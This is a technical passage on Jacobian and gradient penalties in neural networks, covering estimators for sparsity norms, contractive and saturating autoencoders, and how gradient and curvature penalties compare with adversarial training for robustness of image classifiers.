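Suppose v is Gaussian. The i-th entry of Jv is then a sum of independent Gaussians, so it is Gaussian too, and its standard deviation is the Euclidean length of row i. The mean absolute value of a Gaussian is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 times its standard deviation. Adding up the rows gives

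mean of ‖Jv‖₁ ≈ 0.80 × (sum of the row lengths),

which is the row-grouped norm from the previous section, so the penalty favors empty rows, not empty entries. For the identity matrix A and the dense rotated matrix B, the result is 1.60 in both cases. The matrix C, which has one full row and one empty row, scores only 1.13.

Random signs make this worse. A row (1, 0) always gives an absolute value of 1, while a row (1, 1)/√2 gives 1.41 half the time and 0 otherwise, for a mean of 0.71. So A scores 2 and B scores 1.41, and this penalty would push the network toward the dense matrix.

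Probes drawn from the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, can be used to estimate the L1 norm of each row of J. If the entries of v are independent standard Cauchy variables, then the i-th entry of Jv is a Cauchy variable whose scale (its width) is the sum of the absolute values in row i, which is the row's L1 norm. The average absolute value over repeated probes does not converge, because the mean absolute value of a Cauchy variable is infinite, as *Nonlinear Estimators and Tail Bounds for Dimension Reduction in $l_1$* explains. Piotr Indyk proposed using the median in 2000. Half of the absolute values of a Cauchy variable lie below its scale, so the median absolute value over several probes estimates the row's L1 norm.

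The median is inaccurate when there are few probes. With a large number of probes k, its standard error is about 1.57/√k of the true value, so reducing the error to 10% takes about 250 probes. *A PTAS for $\ell_p$-Low Rank Approximation* (2018) proves that adding up such medians gives the L1 norm of a whole matrix to within a chosen relative error, using a number of probes that depends on the error but not on the matrix's size. This is useful for enormous matrices, but for a network with fewer than 250 inputs or outputs, computing the full Jacobian would take less work than using 250 probes.

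Averaging over a batch doesn't reduce the number of probes needed per image. One probe per image is enough for the Frobenius norm because each estimate is unbiased. Here, each image has its own Jacobian and needs enough probes to estimate its own median, so the images in a batch can't share the work. Farnik and colleagues avoid the estimation problem in JSAEs because the Jacobian they penalize has a closed formula.

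### Finite differences with sparse probes

Shrestha and colleagues want a sparse Jacobian for networks that translate between kinds of data, such as upright and rotated digits. Their method changes a few randomly chosen inputs at once and measures how much the output changes. The probe z has S nonzero entries out of n, each drawn from a Gaussian, and

(g(x + δz) − g(x)) / δ ≈ Jz

for a small step δ. Each evaluation takes two forward passes, regardless of n, and further probes at the same input can reuse g(x).

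Their guarantee concerns the number of nonzero entries. An output changes whenever the probe touches at least one of the inputs it depends on, since Gaussian values almost never cancel exactly. If each output depends on few inputs, the probe seldom touches two of them together, so the number of changed outputs is nearly proportional to the number of nonzero entries in J. Let q be the average number of nonzero entries in Jz, multiplied by n/S, and let T be the largest number of nonzero entries in any row. Then

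‖J‖₀ ≥ q ≥ (1 − (S − 1)(T − 1) / (2(n − 1))) ‖J‖₀.

With S = 1, the count is exact on average. In the digit experiment, n = 1,024 and S = 102. A perfect rotation copies each output pixel from one input pixel, so T = 1 and the count is again exact on average. If some row has 10 nonzero entries, the lower bound guarantees only 56% of the true count. With 22 or more, the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing. The bound is therefore informative for a network that is already sparse, but not for a dense one at the start of training.

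A count of nonzero entries gives no gradient, so Shrestha and colleagues instead train with the sum of the absolute values of the finite difference. The bound does not cover this loss, but the Gaussian calculation above shows that, for a given set of touched inputs, each row contributes 0.80 times the Euclidean length of its touched entries. With S = 1, the loss is the entrywise L1 norm up to a constant, so A scores 0.80 and B scores 1.13, the same ratio as their L1 norms. With S = n, it is the row-grouped norm, and both score 1.60. For values of S in between, the loss behaves like an L1 penalty only when a probe seldom touches two nonzero entries of the same row.

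Setting S = 1 makes the variance of the count high. Shrestha and colleagues use 8 probes per estimate on the digits, which with S = 1 would cover only 8 of the 1,024 columns. In their simulations on random sparse matrices with n = 1,000 and T = 10, increasing S sharply reduced the count's variance but increased its bias linearly. On the digits, S = 1 led to mismatched translations, and S = 100 worked much better. The researchers recommend a moderate S.

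The table compares the methods for a network with I inputs and n outputs. It lists the passes needed to evaluate the penalty at one input vector, beyond the ordinary forward pass. Training then has to differentiate through these passes.

| Method | Quantity | Passes | Memory | Bias and variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full Jacobian | Any norm | n backward or I forward-mode | n × I entries if stored; less if summed row by row | Exact |
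| Double backpropagation | Squared length of the loss gradient | 1 backward, shared with the task loss | About twice the usual | Exact |
| Random projection | Squared Frobenius | 1 per probe | About twice the usual for one probe | Unbiased; high variance per probe |
| Gaussian finite difference | Squared Frobenius | 1 forward per probe | One more set of activations per probe | Small bias from the step size; high variance per probe |
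| Longest column | Largest column length | 2m + 1 products for m probes | Grows with m if the probes run in parallel | May pick the wrong column when lengths are close |
| Gaussian probe, absolute values | 0.80 × row-grouped | 1 forward-mode per probe | About twice the usual for one probe | Unbiased for this norm, but not an estimate of L1 |
| Cauchy probes | L1 norm of each row | k forward-mode, about 250 for 10% error | k output vectors, plus what training needs to differentiate them | Error of about 1.57/√k |
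| Sparse finite difference | Between entrywise L1 and row-grouped | 1 forward per probe | One more set of activations per probe | Larger S moves it away from L1; smaller S raises the variance |

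## Contractive autoencoders: small Jacobians for stable features

Drucker and LeCun penalized the derivatives of a network's loss. In 2011, Rifai and colleagues instead penalized the derivatives of a learned code, in a model they called the contractive autoencoder. At the time, researchers often trained each layer of a deep network without labels to produce useful features, then added an output layer and fine-tuned the whole network on labeled examples. Rifai and colleagues wanted features that barely change when the input changes slightly, because they hypothesized that stable features lead to better classifiers.

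### The loss and its formula for sigmoid units

The encoder computes h = s(Wx + b), where s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The decoder computes the reconstruction r(x) = s(Wᵀh + c) with the same weights. The loss is

sum over training inputs x of [ L(x, r(x)) + λ‖J(x)‖²_F ],

where L measures the reconstruction error and J is the Jacobian of the code h with respect to x.

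The slope of the sigmoid is s(z)(1 − s(z)), so the derivative of hidden unit hᵢ with respect to input xⱼ is hᵢ(1 − hᵢ)Wᵢⱼ. Squaring these entries and adding them up gives

‖J(x)‖²_F = Σᵢ (hᵢ(1 − hᵢ))² Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ².

Each hidden unit adds to the penalty the squared slope of its activation function times the squared length of its incoming weight vector. Computing the penalty this way takes about as much computation as the reconstruction error and needs no random probes or extra backward passes. The formula only works for a single-layer encoder, because the Jacobian of a deeper one sums over paths through different units, so the penalty no longer splits into a separate term for each unit.

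A unit at h = 0.5 has a squared slope of 0.25² = 0.0625. At h = 0.95 it is 0.0475², or about 0.0023, roughly 28 times smaller. Changing the unit's bias b can produce this drop without any change to the weights.

Larger weights can lower the penalty too. If a unit's input to the sigmoid is z = 1, multiplying its weights and bias by 4 raises the squared length of the weights 16-fold but moves z to 4, where the sigmoid's squared slope is about 124 times smaller. The unit's contribution to the penalty therefore falls to about an eighth.

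### Saturated units, sparse codes and small Jacobians

A unit is saturated when its input falls on a flat part of its activation function. For the sigmoid, Rifai and colleagues count activations below 0.05 or above 0.95 as saturated. In a sparse code made of sigmoid units, most activations are near 0, so most units are saturated and most rows of the Jacobian are small.

Saturation, sparse activations and a small Jacobian often occur together, but they are different properties. A unit with activation 0.99 is saturated but not sparse. A unit at 0.5 with tiny weights is neither, yet it adds little to the Jacobian. Saturation multiplies a unit's whole row of weights by one small number, which shrinks that unit's row of J without making it sparse. A unit that depended on 500 pixels still depends on all 500, only more weakly.

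In *Saturating Auto-Encoders*, Goroshin and LeCun penalize the distance from each unit's input to the nearest flat region of its activation function, instead of the slope. After the forward pass, computing the penalty takes one operation per hidden unit. With a "shrink" activation, which is zero for small inputs, the penalty equals an L1 penalty on the activations, and the model is an ordinary sparse autoencoder. A unit in a flat region receives no gradient from the reconstruction error, so Goroshin and LeCun started with a penalty coefficient of 0 and raised it to 1 in steps of 0.1.

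They also tried an activation that is linear in the middle and flat at both ends, which favors a binary code. With this activation, the penalty had no effect on black-and-white digits, because the network can copy each pixel to its own hidden unit with large weights. This reconstructs the image perfectly and puts every unit in a flat region, so the Jacobian is zero at every training image even though the code contains every pixel.

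Contractive autoencoders have nearly the same loophole. Their tied weights prevent the network from shrinking the encoder weights and enlarging the decoder weights to compensate, but hidden units can still saturate. Suppose the pixels are binary and each one has its own hidden unit, with a shared weight of 20 and biases of −10 in both encoder and decoder. Each unit then adds less than a millionth to ‖J‖²_F, and the reconstruction is almost exact. Real images have gray pixels and training may never reach such a solution, but the example shows that a tiny Jacobian at the training points does not guarantee useful features.

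### Reconstruction against contraction

The penalty favors a code that ignores small changes to the input in every direction, but reconstruction requires the code to distinguish a training image from others like it. *A Generative Process for Sampling Contractive Auto-Encoders* (Rifai, Bengio and colleagues, 2012) describes the result in terms of the data manifold, the thin curved region of input space near which real data lie. Moving along the manifold turns one plausible digit into another, for example by tilting or shifting it slightly. The code can ignore directions that lead off the manifold without harming reconstruction, because they produce images that never occur in the data.

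We can work out this trade-off exactly for a linear encoder with tied weights, squared error, centered data and at least as many hidden units as inputs. Here J = W at every input, so the contractive penalty is the same as weight decay, the standard penalty on the sum of squared weights. Consider a direction in which the data have variance v, and let w be the encoder's singular value there. The decoder returns a fraction w² of any displacement, so this direction adds

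v(1 − w²)² + λw²

to the average loss. The minimum is at w² = 1 − λ/(2v), or at w = 0 if v is below λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a direction of variance 1 keeps w² = 0.9, while a direction of variance 0.05 gets w = 0. Sensitivity survives only where the data vary enough to pay for it.

A linear encoder is sensitive to the same input directions everywhere. With sigmoid units, the slopes change with the input, so the code can be sensitive to one set of directions near an image of a 3 and another near an image of a 7.

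The number of large singular values of J at a given input shows how many independent input directions the features remain sensitive to. Rifai and colleagues averaged the singular values over validation images from CIFAR-bw, a grayscale version of the CIFAR-10 set of small photographs. The contractive autoencoder had a few large singular values followed by a steep drop. Plain autoencoders, with or without weight decay, showed no such pattern. Rifai and colleagues suggest that the number of large values indicates the local dimension of the data, but this is hard to check because the true dimension is unknown for photographs. A Jacobian of this kind is close to low rank but not sparse, because a single direction can involve many pixels, as when a digit is tilted.

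The singular vectors can also be used to generate images and train classifiers. The 2012 paper generates new images by adding JJᵀε to the code, where ε is random noise, then decoding the result, encoding it again and repeating. The factor JJᵀ squares the singular values, so a direction with a singular value of 1 gets steps 100 times larger than one with 0.1, and the samples stay near the manifold. *The Manifold Tangent Classifier* (2011) uses the leading singular vectors as a local map of the manifold and trains the classifier so that moving along them has little effect on the predicted label. For example, tilting a digit slightly has to change its code so that the tilted digit can be reconstructed, but it shouldn't change the label. In *Representation learning* (2013), Bengio, Courville and Vincent credit Rifai and colleagues with the best MNIST error at the time, 0.81%, among methods with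 no built-in knowledge of images.

### The link to denoising

A denoising autoencoder receives a corrupted input and learns to rebuild the clean one. Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011), in *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*, show that small Gaussian noise acts much like a Jacobian penalty. If the noise ε has variance σ² in each coordinate, then r(x + ε) ≈ r(x) + J_r ε, where J_r is the Jacobian of the reconstruction. Averaging the squared error over the noise gives

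‖r(x) − x‖² + σ²‖J_r‖²_F.

The cross term averages to zero because the noise has mean zero. A full second-order expansion has one more term, the reconstruction error times second derivatives of r, which shrinks as the reconstruction improves.

J_r is the decoder's Jacobian times the encoder's, so training can shrink it by making the decoder less sensitive, without making the features more stable. Rifai and colleagues discarded the decoder after the first stage of training, so they preferred to penalize only the encoder's Jacobian. They also expected that shrinking the decoder's Jacobian would make the reconstruction error harder to reduce.

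### The 2011 experiments

Rifai and colleagues compared six ways to pretrain a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. Five used autoencoders with tied weights, and the sixth used a restricted Boltzmann machine, a probabilistic model that was then the standard choice. For each method, they picked the settings that gave the lowest validation error after fine-tuning. They measured the average Jacobian norm and the share of saturated units before fine-tuning.

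| Pretraining | MNIST error | ‖J‖_F (×10⁻⁴) | Saturated | CIFAR-bw error | ‖J‖_F (×10⁻⁵) | Saturated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contractive | 1.14% | 0.73 | 86% | 47.86% | 2.40 | 86% |
| Denoising, Gaussian noise | 1.18% | 0.86 | 18% | 54.81% | 4.94 | 20% |
| Boltzmann machine | 1.30% | 2.50 | 79% | – | – | – |
| Denoising, random pixels set to 0 | 1.57% | 7.87 | 68% | 49.03% | 4.85 | 81% |
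| Weight decay | 1.68% | 5.00 | 13% | 55.03% | 34.9 | 23% |
| No regularization | 1.78% | 17.5 | 50% | 55.47% | 44.9 | 23% |

The contractive autoencoder had the lowest error on both datasets, although its lead over Gaussian denoising on MNIST was four of the 10,000 test images. Rifai and colleagues report that the Jacobian norm strongly correlates with test error. Ranking the models by norm or by error gives the same order, except for one swap on MNIST, but the sizes of the differences between models match less well. On CIFAR-bw, the two denoising autoencoders have almost equal norms, but their errors differ by nearly six points. The norms for Gaussian denoising and weight decay differ sevenfold, but their errors differ by only 0.2 points. With so few models, trained by different methods, the correlation is weak evidence that a smaller Jacobian caused the lower error.

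The table also shows that having more saturated units does not always mean having a smaller Jacobian. On MNIST, the autoencoder trained with Gaussian denoising had a very small Jacobian norm with 18% of its units saturated, while the unregularized autoencoder had the largest norm with 50% saturated.

In a second set of experiments, Rifai and colleagues stacked two contractive layers and compared them with three-layer networks on seven harder tasks, such as rotated digits and digits on photographic backgrounds. The contractive network was clearly better than all the three-layer networks on three tasks, about level with the best of them on two, and clearly worse on two. It trailed the best network most on digits with random noise behind them, with an error of 10.90% against 6.73% for stacked Boltzmann machines. The other autoencoders did about as badly there. One possible reason is that noise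 is real variation in the data, so a network that has to reconstruct its input has to encode the noise too.

### Flatness away from the training points

The derivatives at a training point describe only the area right around it. To measure contraction farther away, Rifai and colleagues picked random points at a distance r from each validation image and divided the distance between the point's code and the image's code by r. For most models this ratio fell steadily as r grew, because more units saturated. For the contractive autoencoder it rose at first and peaked when r was about the largest distance between two training images. The contraction is therefore strongest close to the data, which could not result from shrinking the code uniformly.

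The code can still change abruptly just outside the flat area, as in the binary-pixel example. *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective* (Rifai, Glorot and colleagues, 2011) addresses this by computing the Jacobian penalty at x + ε instead of x, where ε is again Gaussian noise, with variance σ². If a function f of one variable has zero slope at x, its slope at x + ε is about f″(x)ε, and the average squared slope is about σ²f″(x)². The noisy penalty therefore also penalizes the second derivative without computing it. For a 784-pixel image, this avoids a matrix of more than 600,000 second derivatives per output. The general expansion also has a remainder that involves third derivatives and can be negative.

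For ordinary classifiers trained without pretraining, the error on MNIST was 1.82% with no regularization, 1.33% with input noise alone, 1.31% with the Jacobian penalty alone and 1.19% with both. Noise and the penalty gave nearly the same error, as expected from the denoising argument. ReLU networks seemed to gain less from the added noise, perhaps because they have no second derivatives to shrink except at the borders between their linear regions. The higher-order contractive autoencoder applies the same idea to an encoder, and *The Manifold Tangent Classifier* builds on it.

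### Contraction without a Jacobian penalty

Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025) argue in *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* that ordinary training already makes most autoencoders contract near their data. Weight decay lowers an upper bound on the Jacobian's spectral norm, added noise and masking penalize sensitivity indirectly, and a narrow code of k numbers limits the Jacobian's rank to k.

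They study this by decoding a code, encoding the result and repeating. Where the combined map contracts, nearby codes converge to a fixed point, called an attractor. In the linear example above, each round keeps 90% of a displacement along the direction of variance 1, so 12% is left after 20 rounds and every code drifts toward the code of the average image. A nonlinear autoencoder can have many attractors, but only if the combined map does not contract everywhere, because a map that contracts throughout the code space has only one fixed point.

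Fumero and colleagues trained 30 autoencoders on small images, with codes of 2 to 512 numbers. When the code had 16 numbers or fewer, the attractors decoded to near copies of training images. Longer codes made the attractors look less like training images and reduced the error on new images. They conclude that too much regularization leads to memorization, even in a network that underfits its data. A contractive autoencoder with a very large λ might fail in the same way, but they didn't test this. They varied the length of the code, which limits the rank of the Jacobian and not the size of its entries.

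## Penalizing sensitivity to make classifiers robust

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier give the wrong label. In images, the change is usually too faint for a person to notice. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) reports an attack on a network that labels 84% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Changing each color value by at most 1/255 of its range reduced the network's accuracy to 0%.

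A contractive penalty lowers a classifier's sensitivity to input changes in all directions together, but an attacker needs only one direction in which the classifier is still sensitive. The most harmful direction depends on which changes the attacker is allowed to make.

### The first-order bound

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, with the correct label held fixed. The attacker adds δⱼ to pixel j, where no δⱼ exceeds ε in size. For small changes,

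L(x + δ) − L(x) ≈ Σⱼ gⱼδⱼ.

Each term is at most ε|gⱼ|, and the attacker reaches that value by setting δⱼ to +ε or −ε, whichever matches the sign of gⱼ. The largest possible increase is therefore about ε times the sum of the |gⱼ|, or ε‖g‖₁. This choice of δ is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a well-known attack.

Suppose an image has 784 pixels, the gradient is 0.01 at each one, and ε = 8/255 ≈ 0.031. Then ‖g‖₁ = 7.84 and the loss can rise by about 0.25. The L2 norm of this gradient is 0.01 × √784 = 0.28. If the gradient were instead 0.28 at one pixel and zero at the rest, its L2 norm would be the same, but the loss could rise by only 0.28 × 0.031 ≈ 0.009, which is 28 times less. So among classifiers whose gradients have equal L2 norm, those with sparse gradients are the most robust to this kind of attack.

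Random noise of the same size typically changes the loss by ε‖g‖₂ ≈ 0.009 in both cases. When all 784 pixels matter, the noise's tiny contributions mostly cancel, so an attacker can change the loss more by making them add up. This is impossible when only one pixel matters.

The advantage of sparsity depends on the limit placed on the attacker. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, give the general rule: if the attack has a bounded norm, the loss rises by ε times the dual norm of the gradient. Here are the dual norms for the two gradients in the example:

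| Limit on the attack | Norm of g that matters | Spread over 784 pixels | All in one pixel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest change to any pixel (ℓ∞) | L1 | 7.84 | 0.28 |
| Euclidean length of the change (ℓ2) | L2 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Sum of the absolute changes (ℓ1) | Largest entry | 0.01 | 0.28 |

Against an attacker who can change a few pixels a lot, the sparse gradient is 28 times worse.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also prove that, for a wide class of ReLU networks at initialization, ‖g‖₁ grows as the square root of the number of inputs. A 224-by-224 color image has 192 times as many values as an MNIST digit, so the bound would be about 14 times larger. In their experiments this growth persisted after training, but stronger regularization weakened it.

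### Does adversarial training make gradients sparse?

The standard defense is adversarial training, which trains the network on perturbed images with their correct labels. It usually finds each perturbation by projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small gradient steps and moves the image back within the allowed limit whenever a step takes it outside.

To first order, a simple version of adversarial training is a gradient penalty. If half the loss comes from clean images and half from FGSM images, the average is

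½L(x) + ½(L(x) + ε‖g‖₁) = L(x) + (ε/2)‖g‖₁,

as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out. Since L1 penalties favor sparsity, we might expect ℓ∞ adversarial training to produce sparse gradients. Training on ℓ2 attacks penalizes the L2 norm instead, which has no such preference.

*Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) proves a result of this kind for one-layer models, and reports that deep image classifiers also get sparser attributions (scores for how much each pixel contributed to the label). *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to ReLU networks with one hidden layer, in the limit where the amount of data and the width grow while ε and the weight decay shrink at matching rates. Among the classifiers with the lowest achievable risk, training then picks one that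 minimizes the average L1 norm of the gradient plus a measure of complexity. The theorem covers a close variant of adversarial training, which is identical to the original only for certain losses.

The experiments go beyond the theorem. Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several attack sizes, and also measured public ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet. Networks trained with larger attacks had gradients with a smaller L1 norm and more entries below each threshold. Smaller gradients alone could explain this, but the Hoyer measure of sparsity, which doesn't depend on scale, rose too. Neither training on ℓ2 attacks nor weight decay raised it. The ℓ2 result is the most convincing evidence, because the dual-norm argument predicts it.

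The L1 explanation may be incomplete. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared an adversarially trained network with one trained with a direct L1 penalty. The adversarially trained network's gradients had more entries very close to zero, even though the average entry was slightly larger in size. Nearly all the difference came from the green color channel, and the researchers have no tested explanation for this.

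All of this concerns a single gradient vector per image, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The important pixels can change from one image to the next, and the network's layers can be as dense as before.

### Three things to penalize

*Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017) added λ‖g‖₂² to the loss, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and trained by double backpropagation. This gradient is g = uᵀJ, where J is the Jacobian from the pixels to the label scores and u is the gradient of the loss with respect to those scores. For the usual cross-entropy loss, u is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with a 1 for the correct label and 0 elsewhere. When the network is confident and right, u is close to zero, so g can be tiny even when J is large.

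If the correct one of two labels scores 5 higher than the other, the wrong label has probability 1/(1 + e⁵) ≈ 0.0067, and the length of g is this probability times the length of the gradient of the score gap. Doubling both scores doubles the gap to 10 and doubles its gradient, but the wrong label's probability falls to about 0.000045, so g shrinks 74-fold. The boundary between the labels, where the gap is zero, doesn't move. Training could therefore lower this penalty on correctly labeled images just by making the network overconfident. That does not seem to have happened in Ross and Doshi-Velez's penalized networks, where the probabilities of the other labels stayed small but nonzero.

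A penalty on J itself has the opposite effect, since doubling the scores quadruples ‖J‖²_F. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, justify this penalty with a distance estimate. To first order, the distance from an image to the boundary with another label is the score gap divided by the length of the difference between the two labels' rows of J. That difference is at most √2‖J‖_F long, so

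distance ≥ (smallest score gap) / (√2‖J‖_F).

Dividing all the scores by ten cuts the Jacobian's squared norm 100-fold but leaves the distance to the decision boundary unchanged, because the gaps between scores shrink too. The penalty helps only to the extent that the task loss keeps those gaps wide. A drop in the Jacobian norm, such as the one Hoffman and colleagues measured on MNIST, therefore doesn't by itself show that a network is more robust.

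Both penalties apply at the training images. A global Lipschitz constant K instead bounds how fast the scores can change anywhere in input space, so if the score gap is m, no perturbation shorter than m/(√2K) can change the label. The exact constant is hard to compute for a deep network, so a common substitute is the product of the layers' constants. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024, which may be far above the true value. Some methods therefore force every layer to have a constant of at most 1, which restricts the functions the network can represent.

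### The early experiments

Jakubovitz and Giryes added their penalty in a second phase, after ordinary training. They tested it with DeepFool, an attack that treats the classifier as linear, steps to the nearest boundary and repeats until the label changes. On MNIST, the average perturbation needed to change the label rose from 20.7% to 34.2% of the image's ℓ2 norm, while clean accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.4%. On CIFAR-10, the perturbation rose from 1.2% to 3.4%, and clean accuracy rose from 88.8% to 89.2%. With adversarial training instead, the average perturbation was 22.4% on MNIST and 1.2% on CIFAR-10. Against an attack that changes one pixel at a time, the Jacobian penalty did worse on MNIST than the loss-gradient penalty. Jakubovitz and Giryes suggest that a Frobenius penalty suits ℓ2 attacks better than attacks on a few pixels.

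Hoffman and colleagues also reported that their penalty beat adversarial training on MNIST, against PGD and against a stronger attack by Carlini and Wagner.

These comparisons make the penalties look better than they are, because both papers used an early form of adversarial training based on one-step attacks. Hoffman and colleagues also trained their baseline on perturbations of at most 0.01 per pixel, then tested it with PGD attacks that could change each pixel by up to 32/255, about 12 times as much.

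Ross and Doshi-Velez tested their networks on three sets of small images of digits and letters. The networks resisted perturbations computed on other networks but seemed vulnerable to white-box attacks, which use the attacked network's own gradients. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, combining the penalty with adversarial training protected best against white-box attacks.

### Gradient masking

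Most attacks follow the gradient, so a defense can stop them by making the gradient useless, even though an equally small change to the image would still fool the network. This is called gradient masking, and it happens in defensive distillation, a method from 2016. The network trains with its scores divided by a constant, 50 in Ross and Doshi-Velez's version, and then runs without the division. A gap of 5 between the divided scores in training becomes 250 in use. This makes the wrong label's probability about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is also zero, so FGSM leaves the image unchanged.

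Ross and Doshi-Velez saw this on two of their datasets, where the FGSM images for distilled networks were usually identical to the originals. When they used perturbations computed on a different network, the distilled networks did no better than undefended ones and often did worse.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. They found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking that follows from a defense's design. Some of the seven contained steps with no usable derivative, some randomized the input or the network, and some ran such long computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. To attack them, the researchers replaced the unusable derivatives with approximations, averaged over the randomness, or rewrote the computation.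 These attacks broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partially. PGD-based adversarial training, one of the two defenses that did not rely on masking, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of 0.031 per pixel.

They list five warning signs:

- One-step attacks work better than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks without access to the gradient work better than white-box attacks.
- Attacks with no size limit still fail on some images.
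- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger size limit does not make attacks more successful.

A defense can mask its gradients without showing any of these signs. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticizes the habit of treating the list as a conclusive test.

Jacobian penalties might cause gradient masking, because they make gradients small on purpose. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that white-box attacks on their networks worked better than transferred ones, which is evidence against masking. But they relied mostly on FGSM and its variants, which are weak attacks.

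### Penalizing curvature

A small gradient is reassuring only if it stays small nearby. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, add the second-order term to the approximation of the loss. Let c be the rise in loss that changes the label, and ν the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels), which measures curvature in the most curved direction. The shortest successful perturbation then has a length of at least

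(‖g‖/ν) × (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1).

With c = 1, ‖g‖ = 0.1 and almost no curvature, this is about 10. With curvature ν = 1, it is only 1.32. Making the gradient ten times smaller at the same curvature raises it only to 1.40, and no further reduction can raise it past 1.41. When curvature dominates, shrinking the gradient therefore barely increases it.

Adversarial training seems to reduce curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 38.0% accuracy against FGSM, which takes one gradient step, and 0.2% against 20 steps of PGD, with perturbations limited to 4/255. After fine-tuning on adversarial examples, its accuracy was 61.0% against FGSM and 56.9% against PGD. One step had become nearly as effective an attack as twenty, as we would expect if the loss is close to linear.

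To test whether low curvature causes robustness, they penalized it directly. Their method, CURE, compares the gradient at x with the gradient a short step away:

‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖² / h².

With random directions z and a small h, this estimates the squared Frobenius norm of the Hessian. CURE instead uses directions where curvature tends to be high and a step h large enough to cover the neighborhood an attack can reach. The finite step matters for ReLU networks because their scores change slope only at the borders between linear regions.

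On CIFAR-10, CURE raised ResNet-18's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 0% to 36.3% without training on adversarial examples. Adversarial training reached 43.7%. The paper calls the two results comparable, which understates the seven-point gap, but they do suggest that low curvature accounts for much of the robustness gained from adversarial training.

*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) searches for the perturbation at which the loss differs most from its linear approximation and penalizes that difference. With only two search steps, adversarial training produced a jagged loss surface and 0% accuracy under the strongest attack, while the linearity penalty gave 44.5%. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) penalizes an upper bound on curvature over the whole input space, the second-order counterpart of limiting the global Lipschitz constant.

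### Gradient penalties against adversarial training

For years, results on large datasets were mixed. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) used finite differences to train ImageNet models in 33 hours on four consumer GPUs and reported results competitive with adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues considered the earlier work on large datasets inconclusive or weak and attributed the problem to the activation function.

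They penalized the L1 norm of the loss gradient on clean images only. Their main network was a Swin Transformer, a vision transformer that uses the smooth GELU activation, and they also tried ResNet-50 with different activations. They tested robustness with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, some of which don't use gradients, so gradient masking alone should not defeat it. The table also includes the older CURE result, which used a different dataset and attack.

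| Network and test | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, PGD at 8/255 (2018) | Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| | Curvature penalty | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| | Adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| Swin, ImageNet, AutoAttack at 4/255 (2024) | Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| | Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 51.6% |
| | Adversarial | 77.2% | 56.1% |
| ResNet-50 with ReLU, same test | Gradient penalty | 16.9% | 6.8% |
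| | Adversarial | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU, same test | Gradient penalty | 60.3% | 30.0% |
| | Adversarial | 59.3% | 32.6% |

With GELU, networks trained with the penalty reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training on both architectures, but with ReLU the penalty failed badly. This is consistent with the fact that double backpropagation doesn't account for the borders between the linear regions of a ReLU network. Training with the penalty took 1.85 seconds per batch, compared with 2.94 for adversarial training with three PGD steps and 0.75 for ordinary training.

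Attention probably contributed little to the success on a transformer. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites earlier studies in which transformers were not inherently more robust than convolutional networks trained the same way, and the ResNet-50 results suggest that the activation function was responsible.

Robustness depends on more than the size of the gradient. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained another Swin network so that its gradients lined up with the edges in each image, without penalizing their size. Its accuracy under the same attack was 35.0%.

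It is somewhat puzzling that a penalty on derivatives works this well, given how quickly the linear approximation breaks down. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak et al., 2026) measured how far an image can move before a network's internal representation departs from the Jacobian's prediction by more than 10%. Along random directions, the median distance in seven trained networks was between 0.05 and 0.31 gray levels (one gray level is 1/255), and an attack at 4/255 moves the image more than ten times as far.

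The same study found that adversarial training does not lengthen this range. As the training attacks grew stronger, the range for ResNet-50 stayed at 0.20 to 0.23 gray levels, while the squared length of the Jacobian's prediction fell about 1,700-fold. The actual response fell much less. At its peak, the squared response was 658 times the prediction in the network trained on the strongest attacks, compared with 2.6 times in the ordinary network. Together, these medians give only about a sevenfold fall in the peak squared response per unit of distance, although the two peaks are at different distances. For these networks, the drop in the Jacobian norm greatly overstates the gain in stability along random directions.

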